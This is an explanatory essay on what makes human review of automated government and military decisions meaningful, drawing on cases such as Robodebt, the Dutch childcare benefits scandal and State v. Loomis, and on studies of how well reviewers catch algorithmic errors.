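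The Act is strictest about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, which requires them to look at the individual case. But EU or national lawmakers can remove this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. One practical argument for some flexibility is that a border guard on a night shift may have no trained colleague to ask. However, the exception is not limited to emergencies, and it covers the uses in which a false match is most likely to lead to someone's detention.

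None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The December 2027 date covers law enforcement, according to National Law Review. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

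### American agencies and a face-recognition app

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on, for example, someone's civil liberties, safety or access to government services. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules by having an official sign off on the decision. It might still avoid them by arguing that the output was only one consideration among many.

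For high-impact systems, agencies must test the AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply these practices to existing systems or stop using those systems. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical work. The memorandum gives nobody a right to sue, so compliance depends largely on agencies enforcing the rules on themselves.

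In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app with which officers photograph a person's face and search for it in government records. *WIRED* reported in January 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed the app as high-impact and already in use. ICE had not finished its impact assessment or its arrangements for monitoring the app. Under M-25-21, ICE should have completed the assessment before deploying the app.

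The bigger problem may be what officers do with a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told his staff that it treats an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer may disregard evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. His account, which *404 Media* reported in October 2025, is a political opponent's description of a briefing. If it is accurate, officers can question the person and examine documents on the spot, but they don't have to let what they learn change the result.

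*404 Media* also later reported court testimony that officers in Oregon had used the app to scan one detained woman twice and received two different names, both wrong. The discrepancy could have alerted them that at least one match was false, but a single scan would have given no such warning. One incident is not enough to estimate the app's overall error rate, but it is a good reason not to treat a match as definitive. The department has maintained that its use of the app is lawful.

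### Risk scores and judges

Judges have more time and more legal independence than an officer on the street. For many years, American courts have used software to predict reoffending. The leading case on its use in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016.

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its measures of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret, and that he had a right to an individual sentence, not one based on statistics about other people.

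The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the tool. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must explain the other reasons for the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders as higher risk than it should.

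These limits are sensible but hard to enforce. The trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. This is the counterfactual test, but the person answering it had the strongest interest in passing it. Even an honest judge may not know how much a score influenced them. Judges would provide better evidence by writing down a provisional sentence before seeing the score. The warnings have a similar weakness, because a judge who learns that a score may be too high for some defendants still doesn't know whether it is too high for this one, or by how much.

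The Wisconsin court was also less troubled by secrecy than the European court would be in SCHUFA. It considered it important that Loomis could check the answers about himself entered into the tool. This would help him correct a wrong date of birth or an arrest that never happened, but not challenge the weight the software gave to either.

More recent rules cover chatbots. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for everything issued in their name and advises against using AI for legal research or analysis. The US federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 allows judges and staff to use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. The EU's AI Act classes software that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble states that a human must make the final decision.

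Two American judges had to withdraw faulty orders that same July. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey and Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi later told Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks, and lawyers in the cases spotted the errors. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to read every line of a court order, but a person who receives a wrong benefit decision usually has to find the error alone.

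### Robodebt

That is what happened to several hundred thousand Australians. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was the Australian government's scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare. At full scale it worked like this:

1. Software compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that a claimant had declared every fortnight.
2. If the two didn't match, the system sent the claimant a letter asking them to confirm or explain the difference, usually online. Some needed payslips from several years earlier.
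3. If the claimant did not reply or could not supply the details, the software divided the annual figure evenly between the fortnights.
4. It recalculated the benefit from these averages, treated any difference as a debt and often added a 10% fee.
5. The government demanded the money, sometimes using private debt collectors or taking it from tax refunds.

The third step was the main error. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. For the other half she has no work and correctly receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight. The software spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. It therefore calculates that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight and was overpaid by A$450. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, although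 she owes nothing.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and could get payroll records from employers when claimants didn't have them. At its peak, Robodebt sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly fifty times the earlier rate. The government could not have sent that many if officers had checked each case, and removing the officers was a large part of the expected saving. In practice, claimants had to prove they didn't owe a debt, even though the law still required the government to establish that they did.

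In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, so nearly nine in ten paid at least part of a debt that the government had not lawfully established. Some were frightened, some trusted the official figure, and some no longer had their payslips. This is strong evidence against relying mainly on a right to challenge a decision afterwards, as British law now does for many automated decisions. A fixed formula like Robodebt's might even fall outside the British rules if regulators decided that the software only applied a rule set by humans.

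A clerk dividing the student's income by 26 on paper would have produced the same false debt, so the absence of a human was only part of the problem. Human checking had protected people mainly because officers could look for the actual fortnightly earnings, and a rule against averaging would have protected them too.

People also noticed the problem early. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, so no court considered his reasoning, and few other claimants heard about the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department kept using the formula in all other cases until it conceded a court case in November 2019.

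A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". In 2020 the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials stayed in place throughout. The tax authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. After fraud by organised gangs caused a political outcry in 2013, the authority became much more suspicious of claimants.

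It used a risk model to score applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for a manual check. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why the model had given a family a high score. It also had separate teams that investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them, whether or not there was evidence against each parent. In one case the national ombudsman examined, more than 200 families lost their benefit this way.

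An official then asked the family for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, and a small error could ruin the family. Suppose a family received €10,000 towards childcare and had to contribute €1,000 itself, but could prove paying only €800. An official acting proportionately might have reclaimed a few hundred euros or less. The tax authority's policy was to reclaim the entire €10,000, fifty times the missing amount. If it also labelled the parents' conduct intentional or grossly negligent, it normally refused them an affordable repayment plan. Many families lost savings, jobs or homes.

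Most of these decisions would pass under a simple reading of Article 22, since a person had handled the file. They would do much worse under the ICO's criteria, because the officials checking high-risk applications didn't know the system's reasons and the all-or-nothing policy left them no discretion over the amount. An official who believed that a family had made an honest mistake would still have demanded the full sum, so by the counterfactual test the official had decided very little.

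The model's share of the blame is hard to establish. It affected who came under suspicion, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. But the recovery policy turned a missing receipt into a five-figure debt, including for families whom officials had found without the model. Without the model, the harm would have been distributed differently, but it would have continued.

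Here too, an insider objected in March 2017, when Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards the families in the childminding case and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice. A parliamentary committee described the affair as an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

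Parents had also appealed to judges, who were independent of the tax authority and had each family's file. For years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, ruled that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount, although parliament had not changed the relevant law.

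## What separates a real human decision from a formal sign-off?

The Dutch judges believed for years that the law gave them no choice, whereas advisers in Poland's public job centres were formally allowed to override their software's results but struggled to do so. From 2014 to 2019, the software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the software presented its results in a way that made them hard to check. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

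An official can therefore fail to decide for several reasons at once, and removing one may change nothing. Even with twice the time, a Polish adviser might still have had a manager who banned overrides. Philosophers, psychologists and military researchers have tried to list the conditions for a real decision.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published one of the best-known accounts in 2018. They adapted it from a theory of moral responsibility, under which people control what they do if their actions respond to reasons and come from a process that is their own. They set two conditions for meaningful human control of a machine:

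- Tracking. The system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them. If the reason for an action disappears, the system behaves differently.
- Tracing. The system's conduct leads back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

HMRC's first rollout did badly on both tracking and tracing. The reason for stopping Child Benefit is that a family has left Britain, but the matching responded to a departure record with no return record. The mother in Leeds still lived in Britain, and her payment stopped anyway. Bringing back the wage check improved tracking, because the system then responded to better evidence of where people lived. Tracing is more doubtful, because the imagined reviewer did not know how the matching could fail and the officials who designed the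 rollout had not formally assessed its risks. Perhaps nobody understood the matching well enough.

Tracing can fail even when the operator is highly trained. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems*, give the example of a drone pilot who has a split second to decide whether to strike and so relies heavily on the software's recommendation. If the software is a neural network, it may be hard for anyone, including the pilot who makes the final decision, to work out why it recommended the strike.

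Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to approve each case. A ship's missile defence could meet both conditions if it fires only at incoming missiles and the commander who switched it on knows its faults. An official who approves everything would not make a failing system pass, because the system would still respond to the same facts. Tracking and tracing are therefore a good test of whether people control a system. They are a weaker test of whether anyone decided a particular case, because excellent benefits software could meet both conditions without anyone listening to a claimant.

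It is also hard to say whose reasons count. Robodebt's decisions closely reflected the government's wish to save money but poorly reflected the law on what people owed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean morally relevant reasons, but an auditor would have to decide which reasons qualify before testing anything.

### Four requirements for the person

In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues concentrated on the person who oversees the system. They argued that such a person is effective if and only if they meet four requirements, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, explain in plain terms:

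- Causal power: the person has the means to intervene.
- Epistemic access: they know enough to recognise a risk and reduce it.
- Self-control: they are in charge of their own actions, and not, for example, exhausted or drunk.
- Fitting intentions: they are motivated to do the job properly.

Reviewers can be expert and well-intentioned and still make no difference if they have no power to change how a decision is made. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm worked.

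The EDPS adopts the four requirements but describes the third as "agency", meaning that the person can override the system when appropriate. This wording covers officials who are sober and rested but afraid to disagree, whom the original might miss. Fatigue also matters. Companies that moderate social media for the large platforms often have staff judge violent images within seconds and give them no counselling, and probably no one judges well after a day of this work.

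Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to secure. Staff who handled Robodebt notices could in theory reject a false debt, but their managers' targets rewarded the number of notices, so many processed them without a proper review. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from software designed to reduce bias, some from software that wasn't, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implied. An organisation that wants its reviewers to protect the public therefore has to change what it rewards rather than rely on their good character.

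The four requirements don't include time, but a person needs it to have real epistemic access. Faas and colleagues asked experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each. The experts had 20 minutes in total, or less than 15 seconds an answer. They knew the subject and had a model solution, but many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small, and their purpose was to design better screens, not to count missed errors. Still, the participants' frustration suggests that expertise and goodwill don't make up for a shortage of time.

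### The gate and the switch

Baum and Laux distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by the person's causal role in the decision. In the loop, the person's involvement is constitutive, meaning the process cannot produce a decision without it. On the loop, it is corrective, meaning the process produces a decision by default but the person can step in to stop or change it. Baum and Laux place the boundary between levels 5 and 6 of a well-known engineering scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto.

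A compulsory signature is always constitutive under this definition, however little thought goes into it. The counterfactual test is whether a different judgement would have changed the outcome. A formal sign-off meets the definition but fails the test, because the outcome depends on the person's act and not on their judgement. The payment would have continued if the caseworker had not pressed the button, so the press was necessary. But with a bare screen, a minute per file or a hostile manager, the payment would often have stopped even if the caseworker had assessed the case differently.

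Corrective involvement has the opposite weakness. Suppose a supervisor watches software handle 300 cases and changes five. The supervisor decided only those five, and the other 295 kept the software's default result. Baum and Laux point out that watching without intervening still has value if the supervisor would have stopped a bad result. This is true only of cases the supervisor could have assessed.

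People can correct an automated system long before or after it makes a decision. A car's emergency brake acts too fast for the driver to correct it, but a person can set its sensitivity beforehand, and an analyst can study the logs afterwards. This work can improve thousands of later decisions, but only someone who can step in before today's decision about one family takes effect can change it. A government that needs both individual judgement and protection against faulty software therefore has to provide for both roles.

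A person can also have the right role but see the case only through the software. Baum and Laux test for this by asking whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement independently. A judge who receives a reoffending score can still read the file and hear the defendant, but a surgeon whose headset marks the edges of a tumour may have no other way of seeing them. The dependence is less obvious when an intensive care doctor has used a warning system for so long that they have adopted its criteria for which patients are in danger. That doctor may feel independent, and may sometimes override the system, but has lost some of the ability to notice what it tends to miss.

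### The advice from the EDPS and NATO

The EDPS puts most of the burden on the organisation. It wants the time allowed for review to match the question, since confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether the driver broke the law. Training should cover how the system works, examples of its past failures and what reviewers may do about them. Where a case has no objectively correct answer, reviewers need criteria for what makes an answer good. They must also be able to override the system without fearing open or unspoken consequences. When something goes wrong, the organisation should examine the alerts and procedures before blaming whoever was on duty.

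NATO's research group on meaningful human control worked on the same problem for armed forces. Its report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes 17 possible approaches, including design practices, training and ways to keep people aware of the situation. The group treats control as a property of the people, machines and organisations together, which needs attention throughout a system's life. That is sensible, but it could let everyone assume that the necessary judgement happened somewhere else.

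More practical detail comes from Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, which draws on a 2024 draft of the group's report. The two researchers, from a British defence laboratory, list six dimensions of control:

- freedom to choose among all the available courses of action;
- the ability to change what the system does, in real time or by setting limits beforehand;
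- enough time to take in information, decide and act;
- understanding of the situation;
- understanding of the system;
- the ability to predict how the system will behave and how its surroundings, both physical and digital, will affect it.

A person can have more or less of each of these. Someone with very little has what diplomats in the Geneva talks have begun to call "nominal" control, and is there mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame.

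The two sets of advice differ on timing. The EDPS concentrates on people who can intervene before a result takes effect. Boardman and McNeish accept that this is sometimes impossible, because an enemy may jam communications or a missile may arrive too quickly. In those cases, they say, a commander may have to rely on limits set in advance. This rarely applies to a benefits office, which can nearly always wait a day for someone to read a file.

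### A checklist

Together these accounts suggest six conditions for a real decision. An inspector could check each without reading anybody's mind.

| Condition | What to ask | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information independent of the system | Can the reviewer learn anything about the case that the software did not supply or select? | The imagined HMRC screen, with a departure date and no wage record |
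| Time | Does the working day allow a full reading of every file? | The Israeli officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each target |
| Competence | Does the reviewer know the subject, and how the software tends to fail? | Basque judges and police who reportedly lacked training in a tool for predicting partner violence |
| Authority | Does a refusal stand? | Ofqual's advisory group |
| Real alternatives | Can the reviewer choose something other than the proposal or nothing? | Dutch officials whose policy was to reclaim the whole benefit |
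| No penalty for disagreeing | What happened to the last few people who overrode the system? | Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides |

Organisations probably neglect the first condition most, because it is easy to confuse with understanding the software. A reviewer could know exactly how HMRC's matching worked, including its trouble with unused bookings, and still not know whether this mother had boarded her flight. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as a wage record or a telephone call, could settle that. In some work, no such evidence is available in time. The reviewer can then catch only absurd results, and it would be more honest to treat the decision as automated.

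A reviewer who lacks just one of the six conditions may have no real say in the decision. For example, an expert may have the full file and enough time to study it, but a manager who reverses every refusal. Meeting all six conditions does not guarantee a good decision either, since a lazy or prejudiced reviewer could meet them all. The list leaves out good intentions because an inspector cannot observe them, though an inspector can look at the targets and promotions that influence a reviewer's intentions.

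The checklist also helps interpret agreement rates. An external audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing domestic violence risk, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. A rate that high can mean either that officers reviewed each case carefully or that they copied the recommendation, so an auditor needs to look at their working conditions.

### Three hundred files in a day

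Whether a reviewer has enough time is the easiest condition to check, because it takes only arithmetic. If software flags 300 benefit claims a day and one reviewer works 450 minutes, the reviewer has 1.5 minutes for each claim. If it takes 12 minutes to read a claim properly, the reviewer can judge only 37 a day, or about one in eight.

If the reviewer instead spread the time evenly, each file would get an eighth of the time it needs, and the reviewer might not judge any of them. Even if half of the files needed only three minutes each, those 150 would take up the whole day and leave no time for the rest.

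Suppose that 30 of the 300 flags are wrong. A reviewer who reads 37 files at random and never makes a mistake will find about four of the wrong flags. If the reviewer approves the remaining files unread, about 26 people will wrongly lose their payments, and each of their records will show that a human approved the decision.

If every claim must wait for someone to approve it, 263 unread files pile up every day, or 1,315 in a working week. A manager who sees that backlog will be tempted to ask for faster approvals, which can turn a real decision into a sign-off without anyone changing the rules.

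The agency has three honest options. It could employ eight reviewers, because 300 files at 12 minutes each take 60 hours. It could have the software flag only as many cases as the staff can read, and keep paying everyone else. Or it could admit that software decides most cases and give the people affected the legal protections that apply to automated decisions. The second option would let some fraud through, and the agency should compare that loss with the cost of seven more salaries and with the harm to families it wrongly cuts off.

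All of this depends on the 12-minute figure. An agency could estimate it by timing experienced staff on a sample of files without the software's recommendation. An agency that has never measured it cannot know whether its reviewers have enough time.

### Is the concept too vague to enforce?

Critics say that "meaningful human control" cannot work as law because nobody can say when it is present. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, writes that the lack of clarity limits how useful the term is to policymakers and legislators, and several governments have made the same complaint at talks in Geneva. Boardman and McNeish list the rival terms used in those talks, which combine adjectives such as "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient" with nouns such as "control", "judgment" and "involvement". Their examples include five adjectives and nine nouns,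 enough for 45 phrases. More precise definitions have the same problem. Baum and Laux require an overseer to reduce risk "substantially" and admit that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

The best reply is that the general phrase can stay vague if somebody defines it for each function. "Fit to drive" is also vague, but European law normally limits lorry drivers to nine hours of driving a day, which police can check. A rule for stopping Child Benefit could require that the reviewer sees current wage records, has at least 12 minutes per file on average and can telephone the family before deciding. A rule for a ship's missile defence would instead limit how long the system may run and what kinds of object it may hit.

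NATO's researchers have started to do this by drafting sample engineering requirements for each of the six dimensions. One is that a system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do and act. Each project replaces the bracketed words with a measurable figure, and engineers can then test the system with real users in a simulator. A weapon that allows four seconds would fail if the test showed that its operators needed ten.

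*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) varies the human involvement it requires according to the system's level of autonomy. A person using software that only recommends must actively check its output. Where the software carries out limited tasks itself, the organisation must schedule points at which a person intervenes. For the most autonomous systems, the paper relies on testing before deployment and on limits in military doctrine. The scheme is easy to follow, but the paper's definition of meaningful involvement includes "upstream design authority", so an official who approved a design years earlier could satisfy it without considering a particular attack.

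Specifying each function therefore solves only part of the problem, because it also matters who sets the figures. An agency that wants speed could declare 90 seconds sufficient for a file that takes 12 minutes to review. The figures should come from tests, and someone outside the agency should be able to challenge them. These tests are at an early stage. Van Diggelen, who chairs several NATO groups on the subject, was still proposing methods for analysing, designing and evaluating human control in 2023, and the summary of a later NATO STO symposium included a call for robust ways to measure it.

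Even precise rules can conflict when countries fight together. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, imagines two NATO members that jointly operate an automated chain from sensor to weapon but have different thresholds for permitting lethal action. He proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the system enters service. The allies would still need to agree which threshold applies. The stricter one seems the better default, since a country could otherwise take part in an attack that its own rules forbid.

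## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

Reviewers with enough time, information and authority may still miss the software's mistakes or overrule it when it is right. Their review improves accuracy only if they correct more mistakes than they add. Researchers have tested this in a bail court, a child-protection office and many laboratories, and their results seem to conflict.

### The arithmetic of review

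Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors, which leaves 30. But the reviewer also overturns 3% of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds about 28 errors. The total rises from 50 to about 58.

This reviewer has some skill, since they are 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. But there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so they still introduce more errors than they correct.

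More than half of the reviewer's overrides are mistakes, but an auditor who only counted overrides would miss this. The reviewer overturns about 48 recommendations in 1,000, or nearly 5%, which might look right because the software is wrong 5% of the time.

In general, let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces errors only if

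c × e > f × (1 − e)

The left side is the share of all recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer changes from right to wrong. With c at 40% and f at 3%, the two sides are equal when the software is wrong about 7% of the time.

| Software's error rate | Errors in 1,000 before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
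| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 30 | about 36 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | about 28 | about 58 |
| 7% | 70 | 28 | about 28 | about 70 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |

If an agency cuts its software's error rate from 10% to 1% and keeps the same reviewer, the reviewer therefore goes from reducing mistakes to causing most of them. At a 5% error rate, the reviewer would have to catch more than 57% of the errors, or wrongly overturn no more than about 2% of the correct recommendations, to reduce mistakes overall.

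### Adding software to people, and people to software

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an official usually does in government.

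The experiments used different measures, so the researchers expressed each result as the difference between two averages, in standard deviations. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

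Giving software to officials who now decide alone would probably make an agency's decisions more accurate. But if the software is more accurate than the officials, letting them overrule it would probably make decisions less accurate. Adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone where the AI was better than people. The combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI, with a gain of 0.46 compared with people alone.

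Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this can happen. The AI was right 73% of the time in both, and the researchers used the same screens and drew participants from the same pool. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Compared with using the AI alone, involving people lowered accuracy on the reviews and raised it on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

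The results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular office. Many participants were students or people doing small paid tasks online, who may care less about a wrong answer than an official does.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 real cases before 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. By law, judges could consider only those risks, but they were free to disagree with the algorithm. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

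It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this in three steps.

1. The court's rota assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people.
2. The researchers used the behaviour of people whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar people would have behaved if strict judges had released them.
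3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, was compared with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest scores.

The third step matters because a judge could reduce misconduct by jailing more people. At the same release rate, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

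The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they lowered their release rate for other defendants by as much as 12 percentage points, according to a chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

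This is probably the best evidence against relying on human overrides, but it has two weaknesses. First, the result depends on the estimate of how detained people would have behaved. Without that estimate, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm. Second, the judges had poor conditions for review. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Judges who questioned defendants might have done better.

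### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced more encouraging evidence. Workers on the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each family from 1 to 20. The tool labelled some high-scoring cases "mandatory" investigations, but workers could still close these with a supervisor's approval.

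The tool sometimes failed to retrieve parts of a family's history and counted them as zero, so it showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and examined decisions on 11,802 calls.

The workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those who should have scored higher and to about 30% of the rest. Their judgement seems to have been sound, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

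Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They sent investigators in 66% of all the cases the tool labelled mandatory, and in 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake, so they were only slightly more sceptical of the mistaken labels. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from closing these cases.

Putting these percentages straight into the formula for review would be wrong. A "wrong" score here means one that the tool should not have displayed, but even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction, so a worker who ignores a correctly calculated score of 19 because the caller described a harmless misunderstanding has not necessarily made a mistake.

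The workers also had advantages that others may lack. They heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who started after that would do as well, which is part of the wider problem of losing skills.

### Advice that fits what people already think

Whether people catch an error can depend on whom it harms. In three Dutch experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether an algorithm or a person made it, if the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

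The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this prejudice. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement might not last.

*‘Just like I thought’* describes a similar tendency among Dutch police officers who tried a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these could catch an error that struck them as odd, but would probably miss one that confirmed their own prejudices. In the European Commission's experiment, hiring and lending professionals followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones, which raises the same concern.

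A recommendation can also influence people by changing the consequences of disagreeing. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision 30% to 40% more likely. One plausible explanation is that judges expect less blame for releasing someone if the algorithm recommended leniency.

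The effect can also make decisions harsher. In June 2017 a risk tool for American immigration detention stopped recommending release. It then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release. The change must have made the tool wrong more often by its own earlier standard, and human review did little to correct the added errors.

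### Friend or enemy aircraft

Researchers have less evidence from real decisions in military review, so they have relied on simulated tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

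People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

The pattern is plausible, but people who changed their answers were not necessarily making errors. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer to anybody's advice. The top end of the curve is also uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions that tested their knowledge of AI.

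In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for differences such as performance during practice, the researchers estimated that a cadet who received wrong AI advice in an easy round would switch to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a member of the public.

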